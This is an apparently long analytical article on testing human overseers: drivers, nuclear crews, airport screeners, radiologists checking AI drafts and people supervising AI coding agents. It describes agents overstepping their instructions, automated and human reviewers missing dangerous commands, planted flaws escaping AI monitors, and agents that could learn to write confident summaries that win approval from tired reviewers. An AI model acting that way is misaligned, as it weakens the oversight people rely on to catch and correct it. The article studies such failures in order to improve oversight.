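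That qualification resolves much of the conflict. The more advanced system did more of the driving and also gave a timely request to take over, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. To isolate the effect of the extra automation, researchers would have to give both groups the same warning or none. Drivers who were reading or playing a game would probably have handled a silent failure very badly. But the results show that more automation need not worsen recovery if the designers also change how people learn that they are needed.

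A more reliable system may still be safer even if drivers recover from a smaller share of its failures. Suppose system A fails once every 1,000 hours and drivers recover from 90% of its failures, while system B fails once every 10,000 hours and drivers recover from only 60%. On average, system A would have one unrecovered failure every 10,000 hours, and system B would have one every 25,000 hours.

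| System | Failures in 100,000 hours | Share recovered | Crashes in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| B | 10 | 60% | 4 |

System B causes fewer than half as many crashes. However, a manufacturer that tested recovery with system A and assumed the same 90% recovery rate for system B would predict one crash instead of four. Each substantial improvement in reliability therefore requires a new takeover test. Higher reliability also makes the test harder to run, because an afternoon session cannot recreate thousands of hours of service without a failure.

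### Validating a nuclear control room

Nuclear regulators test whole crews, who may have minutes or hours to manage an event. Under NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing human factors in nuclear plant design, a company with a new control room carries out *integrated system validation*. Operating crews work through realistic events in a simulator that reproduces the control room's displays, alarms and procedures, to find out whether the people and equipment together can run the plant safely.

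*Crews.* The participants should be qualified operators who resemble the plant's future staff. The company should not use members of its design team or people who took part in earlier trials of the design, because they would know it too well. The tests should cover the smallest permitted crew as well as the normal one, since a layout that suits five people may overload three.

*Scenarios.* The company samples a range of plant conditions, including normal operation, failed instruments and accidents. It also samples different kinds of task, and circumstances that make the work harder, such as fatigue or a sudden rise in workload. The guide warns against a sample dominated by scenarios that are easy to stage, follow the textbook, or are bound to turn out well. With such a sample, a company could run dozens of trials without testing a crew on anything difficult.

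*Pass criteria.* Before the trials, the company specifies which measures will decide whether the design passes and what result is required on each. One might be whether the crew completes a vital safety action within a time limit. Other measures, such as workload and situation awareness, help explain the result. A crew that barely meets the time limit and is exhausted has still passed, but its workload score is a reason to re-examine the design.

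*Failed trials.* If a result misses any pass criterion, the company has to resolve the problem before it can treat the design as validated, even if other crews had good results. It looks for the cause, which may be a confusing display, an unclear procedure or poor training, then corrects it and checks the correction.

The ambulance service, by contrast, decided in advance how many errors its dispatchers could miss. A stricter standard makes sense here because a plant has few crews, so a success rate would be very imprecise. If six crews faced a scenario once each and all succeeded, the company could rule out only failure rates above about 39%. If one of the six failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to 64%. The failed trial is more useful for finding out what is wrong with the design than for estimating a failure rate.

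Investigating each failure also has a weakness, because a company under pressure may blame an unusual mistake by one operator and only add a paragraph to the training course. If the same crew then repeated the scenario, the correction would look effective because the crew would know what was coming. A fairer check would use a different crew and a changed version of the scenario that poses the same difficulty.

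The crews also know that they are taking part in a validation, so the result is better evidence that alert crews can diagnose and manage a fault than that a crew would notice one during a quiet night shift. The thorough sampling of scenarios does not remove this limit.

### From the simulator to real operation

Simulator results can be too pessimistic. Nobody can get hurt, so participants may take less care or react less urgently than on the road. Many simulators also lack the forces a driver feels when a real car swerves, which help her judge how hard to steer.

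Pipkorn found milder effects outside the simulator. In one test-track experiment, 17 people drove through simulated roadworks by hand and after short and long periods of automated driving. All got through without hitting a cone, and they drove about as well after automation as without it. Earlier simulator studies had reported slower responses and more violent manoeuvres.

The simulators don't explain the whole difference. On the track, participants had already practised driving through the roadworks manually, and the request to take over came five or six seconds before the roadworks came into view. In a typical simulator study, the request came at the same moment as the obstacle, with seven seconds or less to a collision at 120 km/h. Drivers who had been using automation spent part of that time putting their hands back on the wheel, while drivers in the manual group could react at once.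 The same delay would occur on a road if the car gave such a late request, but it doesn't show that automation had reduced drivers' awareness.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between a simulator's realism and takeover times. This offers limited reassurance about real roads, because only five of their 129 studies used a real car and the comparison was mainly between simpler and more sophisticated simulators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulators may show the correct direction of an effect even when the times in seconds are wrong.

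People can also perform better in simulators and on test tracks than they would in real use. Participants know that researchers are watching them, and in Victor and colleagues' experiments there were two other people in the car. Participants also saw the automation work well for only thirty minutes, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had relied on GPS for years. All the participants in Pipkorn's experiments worked for Volvo Cars, and although none of them was developing automated driving, other drivers may understand a car's limits less well.

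Simulators are therefore more reliable for comparing two designs than for predicting how many drivers will crash. If one alert gets far more people to take over than another in a simulator, the same may well be true on the road. To predict crashes, testers should first check their simulator by staging the same harmless event in it and in a real car.

Suppose drivers respond to a routine request after 2.5 seconds in the simulator and 3.5 seconds on the track. A manufacturer whose design allows three seconds would have to reconsider it, even though the simulator result was within the limit. But the one-second difference may not apply in an emergency, because people with plenty of time often choose to use it. A tester could stage more urgent events on the track with soft obstacles, as the Swedish researchers did, but she couldn't safely do the same in traffic or on an airliner carrying passengers.

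## Planting known errors in live review work

People in a simulator know they are being tested. To find out how overseers perform on an ordinary day, a tester can put known errors (called planted or seeded errors) into their real work and count how many they catch. Airport security has long used this method to test screeners.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening passengers and baggage at about 440 airports. Its X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, which adds a picture of a gun, explosive or other threat to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should spot the threat and call for a search. Because the threat exists only on the screen, nobody is in danger if she misses it.

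*Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, gives three purposes for the projections. They measure how well screeners recognise threats, keep them attentive, and give them practice with items they rarely see. Each airport's security director reviews the scores every month, and screeners who identify less than a target percentage of the projected threats, which TSA keeps secret, have to take remedial training.

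GAO did not report how well screeners performed nationally because it judged the data too incomplete. Some airports had not sent their scores to TSA's central database, although TSA policy required it. According to GAO, TSA issued new procedures in October 2016 for collecting the scores.

### Covert tests of the whole checkpoint

In a covert test, a tester tries to get a real object, such as an inoperable handgun or a simulated bomb, past security. TSA's main programme ran about 6,500 of these tests a year, or roughly 15 per airport. An officer who misses the object must stop doing that screening task until she completes remedial training.

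| | Threat image projection | Covert test |
|---|---|---|
| What the screener faces | A picture of a weapon in a real bag | A person or bag with a real object |
| What it tests | Whether she recognises the weapon and calls for a search | Equipment, procedures and staff together |
| Main advantage | Frequent enough to score each screener every month | Shows whether a weapon would get through |
| Main weakness | Cannot reveal a scanner that fails to show a real weapon | Too few tests to score individuals |

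In spring 2015 the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, sent testers through checkpoints with objects hidden on their bodies. He found failures of technology, procedures and people, according to a U.S. House hearing record. Even a screener with a perfect score on projected images could have missed these objects, because they never went through the baggage X-ray.

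TSA then gave nearly all its screeners an eight-hour course. But the Inspector General found problems with their performance again in 2017, and his office's 2019 testimony to Congress still described "persistent and troubling problems" (DHS OIG, 2019). The government classifies the detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether screeners improved between tests.

A failed covert test also needs investigation before anyone can fix the cause. GAO observed in 2008 that a test may fail because the equipment does not detect the object, the officer does not follow the procedure, or the procedure is too vague. A missed projection points more directly to the screener, since the weapon's image was certainly on her screen.

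GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined how TSA ran its covert tests and used the results. TSA headquarters staff repeated the tests that airport staff ran to compare the results, but GAO concluded that TSA still could not ensure the quality of the airport-run tests. TSA was also slow to act on the vulnerabilities it found. Its inspectors had submitted nine for repair since 2015, and TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases, TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

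### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something if they rarely encounter it, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In the best-known demonstration, a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for a target. According to the figures usually cited, they missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

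Searchers who rarely find a target may miss more of them because they stop looking sooner or because they want more evidence before reporting one. The false alarm rate can help distinguish these explanations. If a higher threshold for reporting were the only cause, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% would come with a large fall in false alarms, for example from 5% to about 0.5%.

The prevalence effect can make a test with planted errors misleading. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft 20,000 X-ray reports a year, and a radiologist must approve each one. About 1% of the drafts, or 200 a year, contain a serious error. Suppose also that the radiologists behave like Wolfe's volunteers. If the hospital runs a test in which half the drafts contain errors, it will measure a miss rate of 7% and expect them to miss 14 errors a year. In their ordinary work they will miss 30%, or 60 a year.

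The radiologists catch 93% of errors while errors are common, so planting errors can also improve oversight for as long as it continues. But the hospital can't use that rate to predict what share they will catch after the planting stops.

A lower planting rate reduces this distortion but takes longer. If the hospital plants errors in 1% of drafts, radiologists will see errors in about 2% of drafts instead of 1%, and the hospital will need 5,900 drafts to collect 59 planted errors. It can check for distortion by planting errors in 1% of drafts for half the radiologists and 5% for the other half. If the second group catches a larger share of its planted errors, the detection rate without any planting is probably lower than either group's rate. The effect may be larger or smaller than Wolfe's, because radiologists are experts and checking a report is a different task from searching for a target.

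### A procedure for AI review

The hospital could plant errors in its AI's draft reports as follows.

1. *Build the errors.* The hospital starts with the most dangerous mistakes, such as a draft that leaves out a tumour. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest two sources. Editing correct drafts produces as many errors as the tester needs, but they may not resemble the AI's own. Reusing mistakes that the AI really made solves this problem, but the supply is limited. It also contains only mistakes that somebody noticed, which may be easier than the rest. Two specialists working separately should confirm each error and the right answer.
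2. *Set the rate.* A computer chooses at random which drafts to alter, at a rate close to that of real errors. It includes the conditions that the hospital wants to test, such as the last hours of a night shift.
3. *Hide them.* An altered draft should have the same layout, writing style and arrival time as any other. As few people as possible should know which drafts contain planted errors.
4. *Remove them before harm.* A second radiologist has already read the X-ray and written a correct report. The software sends that report when the first radiologist signs, whatever she decided, or after a short time limit if she hasn't signed. A coordinator can cancel the test at once if she phones the ward about the patient. The hospital should test this safeguard before it plants anything.
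5. *Score the response.* The hospital records whether she flagged the error, corrected it properly and did so in time. It also counts how often she wrongly changed correct drafts.
6. *Debrief.* She learns about the planted error soon after her decision, while she still remembers the case. The hospital asks what she saw and why she accepted or rejected the draft.
7. *Rotate.* The hospital retires each planted error once staff have seen it and regularly adds new kinds.

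The results can also help estimate how many real errors radiologists miss. If radiologists catch 80% of planted errors and find 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and they missed about ten. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

The method suits work in which a person approves each output before it takes effect, because the software can withdraw a planted error after the reviewer decides. It suits the ambulance service much less, since its software sends ambulances by itself and a wrong ranking could delay help immediately. The service could add fictional calls instead, but on a busy night these would take dispatchers' attention away from real patients, so a simulator would be safer.

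### Leaks, blind spots and punishment

Once staff learn to recognise planted errors, the test overstates how many real errors they catch. If radiologists recognise 40% of the planted errors as tests and catch all of those, but catch only 60% of the rest, the hospital will measure a detection rate of 76%, although the rate for real errors is 60%. To check whether radiologists can spot the tests, the hospital can put some correct drafts through the same editing process without adding an error. If radiologists query these more often than untouched drafts, they are probably noticing signs of editing.

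Planted errors also test only how well people catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Radiologists who often see planted omissions may look harder for omissions and overlook a report that describes the wrong patient. The hospital should have specialists check a random sample of approved reports for errors of any kind. It could also ask someone from outside the project to design some of the planted errors.

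Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, and should agree to how it will use the results before the tests begin. They needn't know when the errors will appear. Knowing about the tests may make staff more careful at first, but few people can stay on alert all year. If the hospital kept the tests secret and staff found out, they might start treating every odd case as a trick.

Punishing people for low scores is unfair when each person sees only a few planted errors. Take a radiologist who catches 90% of errors in the long run. If she sees five planted errors a month and must catch at least four, she has about an 8% chance of failing in any month and a 64% chance of failing at least once a year. Fear of punishment also gives staff a reason to warn one another about the tests or to query almost everything. The hospital should use individual results for coaching and judge the oversight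 arrangement by the whole group's results.

### How soon to test again

A good result becomes out of date as people lose practice. Gan and Gan model this for organisations whose staff use an automated checker, such as a program that marks doubtful statements in the AI's drafts. Their model assumes that the sensitivity measure d', when squared, is the sum of three independent contributions:

d'² = untrained ability + trained skill + the checker's contribution

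In one of their examples the contributions are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. At a false alarm rate of 5%, staff catch 91% of errors with the checker and 50% without it. Skill then changes from one period to the next:

skill next period = (share retained × skill now) + gains from practice and training

Practice costs time, so an organisation that minimises its total costs will pay for less of it if a better checker makes human skill less valuable. Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations with different checkers:

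| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Planting errors while the checker is working would make the third organisation look best, although it is the least prepared for a failure. An organisation therefore also needs to plant errors in sessions without the checker, using cases that specialists have already verified.

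The simulations assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed, that errors are equally common before and after the failure, and that people and the checker provide independent evidence. They also leave out automation bias. Some real-world evidence is consistent with the simulations. In an observational study that Gan and Gan cite, the detection rate for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI after doctors began using AI routinely. But the study can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients.

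Gan and Gan don't give a timetable for retesting, but we can use the model to calculate one. Suppose radiologists catch 80% of planted errors without the checker, at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the hospital wants them to keep catching at least half. Suppose also that they get no further practice and lose an assumed 10% of their trained skill each month. Their detection rate would fall to about 51% after eight months and 48% after nine.

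A retest at eight months would be too late if retraining takes four months to work. The hospital would have to start retraining by the fifth month, when radiologists would still catch about 61% of errors. It should retest before then and start retraining if the catch rate has fallen to about 61%, even though this is well above its minimum.

With 100 wrong drafts in each test, a fall from 80% to 61% is unlikely to be due to chance. But a fall to 73%, which the model predicts after two months, could easily be due to chance. To confirm a decline that early, the hospital would need larger tests. It could also schedule regular practice without waiting for proof. US nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Each operator also takes an annual test.

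Skill will fade at different rates for different tasks, so the hospital should estimate each rate from repeated tests and records of actual practice. Random error in the scores makes skill appear to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test into two halves and using one to correct for random error in the other.

### Flaws that pass both the AI and the reviewer

Some organisations have so much AI output that another AI reviews it first and people see only a small selection. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should require AI companies to report how well this works. "Handoff" is their term for companies delegating AI research and development, including review and decisions, to AI agents. They cite Anthropic's figures, which show that automated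 monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and people review about 50 of them.

One proposed measure is the share of planted flaws, such as a hidden way into a computer system, that escape both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The flaws should appear across all AI activity, because testing reviewers only on the cases that reach them would miss the flaws the monitors overlooked.

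Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws. The monitors flag 900, and an automated filter passes 600 of those to human reviewers, who recognise 480. The reviewers catch 80% of the flaws they see, but only 48% of those planted. Pistillo and colleagues describe an escaped flaw as one that neither the monitors nor the people identify. On a literal reading, only the 100 flaws that the monitors missed would count as escaped, even though nobody acted on 420 of the flaws that the monitors flagged. A company should count a flaw as caught only if a person, or a system authorised to stop it, would have done so.

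The other measure is the time from the AI's action to effective mitigation. It has three parts: the delays before a monitor flags the action, before a person starts to review it, and before somebody fixes the problem. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so faster alerts would have made little difference.

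This measure can also show when reviewers are overwhelmed. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster without a test.

Apollo has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures, but it reports finding no published test of the human reviewers behind them. Apollo acknowledges that such tests would probably overstate how well reviewers detect real failures, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

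### Paying people to look for rare errors

Even reviewers who can spot errors may stop looking if they almost never find any. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to check becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, an organisation may then sensibly delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or do without human review.

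Suppose checking a draft costs a radiologist $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. The hospital pays her a reward for every report that turns out to be correct. If she approves a draft unread, it is still usually correct, so checking increases her expected pay only when the AI is wrong:

expected gain from checking = AI error rate × 80% × reward

The reward has to rise as errors become rarer, or the gain won't cover her $1 of effort. The table compares this reward with a bonus for catching planted errors, assuming the hospital plants errors in 5% of drafts.

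| AI error rate | Reward needed for each correct report | Bonus needed for each planted error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $25 |
| 1% | $125 | $25 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $25 |

Nearly every report is correct, so the hospital has to pay the reward for nearly all of them. It pays the bonus for only four drafts in 100, which costs an average of $1 per draft.

Yin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Under any payment rule based only on whether final answers are correct, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Planting errors avoids this problem because the tester controls how often the AI is wrong, whereas checking a random sample of answers doesn't help because the AI is usually right on those too.

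The hospital could also pay a bounty for each real error found. The proof doesn't cover bounties, because they depend on both the final answer and whether the AI's draft was wrong. But if one draft in 1,000 contained an error, the bounty would have to be $1,250, and a radiologist might go weeks without earning one. Planting errors would let the hospital make smaller, more regular payments.

It is uncertain whether the bonuses would work in practice. Yin and colleagues assume that people weigh pay against effort, and they calculate reviewers' effort rather than observe it. Professional pride or fear of harming a patient may make radiologists check carefully without a bonus. However, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident.

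The model also leaves out false alarms. In a real hospital, a radiologist paid only for catching errors could earn every bonus by querying every draft, so the hospital would have to deduct something for needless queries. If she could recognise planted errors without checking the X-ray, she could collect the bonuses and approve all other drafts unread. A bonus can't help her find an error she lacks the skill or information to recognise.

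Planted errors can therefore reduce the cost of motivating people, but they don't make real errors cheaper to find. If each check costs $1, catching a real error costs $12.50 when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and $1,250 when it is wrong in 0.1%, not counting the cost of planting errors. Spending $1,250 may be worthwhile to find a missed tumour, but probably not a spelling mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that in their setting it is best to automate the cases in which the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones. Reviewers would then find errors more often, which should also reduce the prevalence effect. But nobody would review the confident cases, and the AI can be wrong about those too. Before adopting this arrangement, the hospital should have specialists read a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the AI's conclusions.

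## Testing people who supervise AI agents

Supervising an AI agent is harder than checking an AI's draft of a radiology report, where the radiologist reviews one report and nothing happens until she signs it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A person sets the goal and the agent works through the steps. Most of the evidence concerns agents that write software, because programmers were the first to use agents widely.

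### What changes for the overseer

The overseer has to follow a long sequence of actions, many of which need a decision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the volume in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. Each of the other 720 reached outside the sandbox and would normally have stopped the work until a person approved it.

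These requests can be hard to judge because they usually show a command but not its effects. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a set-up script authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for them to decide.

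Supervisors may also have no time to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes incidents in which users regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished.

If the agent finishes, its work usually looks complete. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. It also identifies four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result. A person may be good at one kind and bad at another, so a tester has to decide which to test.

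### Silent defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people review finished work. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Some had done so deliberately, because the task was unimportant or the AI had been reliable. Others realised only afterwards that they had done so. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

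In the main experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced correct code once, a silent defect once and a visible failure once, in varying order. Participants had to run automatic checks and could not hand in code that failed them. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions. Code with a visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained the problem.

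Participants readily identified the visible failures, but the design made this easy, since they could not move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
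| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, including two fixed by another route | 10 | 18 |

Most failures occurred when participants checked the agent's work but did not choose a check that would reveal the error. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of an error but did not recognize it.

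Participants were nearly as confident in their solutions when they failed to fix a defect as when they succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix (79%). Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. Showing them their first-round results did not significantly improve how well their confidence matched their success in the second round.

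Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more useful. They averaged 4.14 when participants caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. But they were useful only for comparing one person's ratings with each other, so a manager could not use them to rank staff.

Typing activity was also a poor guide to how well participants reviewed. They spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Anyone judging reviewers by keystroke counts could therefore mistake the better ones for idle ones. Successful attempts also took longer (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), although participants probably spent some of that time making the repair.

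The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants had seen their first results by then, and one reported having begun to suspect a trap. The first round is therefore the better guide to how an unsuspecting overseer would perform, just as the first automation failure is for drivers. With 36 people, the 95% confidence interval for the first-round rate runs from about 16% to 44%. Success also depended on the defects chosen, ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

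A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because just six people contributed to the second figure.

Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. The six beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. Real projects have more at stake, which could make people more careful, but they are also larger, which makes defects harder to find.

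### A clearer record of what the agent did

Better displays might help people find the right thing to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that does tasks in a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots.

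In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Together, the person and agent made errors in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

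The second study compared three kinds of summary of an agent's completed work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist was also the slowest, at about nine minutes for each wrong answer. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

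In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface that linked each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time for each answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
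| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. They wrongly rejected two with the standard interface and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface.

With so few people, the time saved on catching errors could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant. Confidence may have risen because the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface displayed a green tick beside it, giving the overseer a second reason to believe the mistake.

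### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). Developers can therefore check the finished code carefully without closely reviewing what the agent does while writing it, even though an action such as deleting a database may leave no trace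 in the code.

However, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people miss dangerous requests. As with override rates, its meaning depends on how many requests are unsafe. Users who approve 97% of 1,000 requests refuse 30. If five of the 1,000 were unsafe, the refusals could include all five or none. If 100 were unsafe, users approved at least 70 of them.

A reviewer can approve nearly all requests and still be good at detecting violations, because most real requests are harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. In artificial tests that OpenAI designed, it rejected 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

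Anthropic argues that users scrutinise other decisions more, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. But users may reject a sensible plan because they want something different, so this rate doesn't necessarily show closer scrutiny. Only an independent audit could establish the share of unsafe requests. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible doesn't measure that share, because a user may want an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

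Planting a dangerous request avoids the problem. Anthropic hired a research vendor to do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester faced only one dangerous request, which is good design because nobody had learned to expect it. But the testers worked in an artificial environment, and some may have clicked through because none of their own files were at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret unless the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous request, because people who reach 50 requests may be those who click fastest.

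Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most permission requests, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

Automated reviewers do much worse in some other tests. Anthropic found that an earlier version of its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its agent had gone too far, and warned against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) paired dangerous tasks with "safe twins", in which the corresponding command does no harm. In one set, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm when Claude Code's automated reviewer was used.

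The study's own reviewer, CAPER, receives a report of what a command would do. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 1.0% of their safe twins. Without the report, it blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe twins. The study was testing its own product, but the comparison suggests that a reviewer needs to know a command's effects, not just be strict, and this may also be true of people.

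### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that with current agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". The user must do her own job while following the agent's plan, its tools and text that arrives faster than she can read. After enough routine requests for approval, she grants them out of habit. Over months, she also does less of the underlying work herself and loses the skill she needs to spot mistakes.

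They add that this could become a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval from tired people, who then check even less.

Their remedies include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions for a single review, enforcing breaks, and having staff regularly work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to detect when an overseer needs a rest or retraining.

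They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions during a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these can help, but note that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

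The case for oversight by exception also starts from the same fatigue. If people approve nearly everything, constant requests give little protection and may lead users to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues say that automated review lets Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often, leaving people free to handle the few cases that need them.

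Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9% over a similar range of experience. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring.

The evidence is stronger for short-term fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% fits the claim about fatigue, though the problem of interpretation described above still applies. The interface study supports the reply about better explanations, since a clearer display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill helps people catch defects, so losing that skill would matter. But they tested people in a single session and found no link between experience with agents and success.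 To test the long-term claim, researchers would have to assign people to work with or without agents for months and measure their unaided skill before and after.

The interruption figures are weak evidence that oversight by exception catches dangerous errors. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. People who step in when they notice a problem will also miss errors that look correct, as most participants did with silent defects.

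The two positions have more in common than they seem to, since Mitchell and colleagues also want to limit what an agent may do without approval and save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. The two sides disagree mainly about whether someone who is rarely needed will stay capable of helping. Developers of automated reviewers mostly measure the software's performance, so their results cannot settle that question.

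### Varying the number of requests and the visibility of the error

None of these studies separates the effect of many requests from the effect of an error that is hard to see. A company could separate the two by giving everyone the same task and the same error.

In one possible test, participants supervise an agent that is reorganising the files of a software project. They first spend 20 minutes adding their own work to the project, so that they have something to lose, and they receive a bonus if the finished project works. The agent's 150th action runs a clean-up script that deletes temporary files and also the only copy of some customer data. The test runs on a copy of the project, so no real data is at risk.

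The company replays the same recorded actions to everyone and divides participants at random into four groups:

| | 10 earlier requests | 100 earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| *Silent error:* the request names the script, which participants can open and read | Group A | Group B |
| *Visible error:* the same request also states that the script will delete customer data | Group C | Group D |

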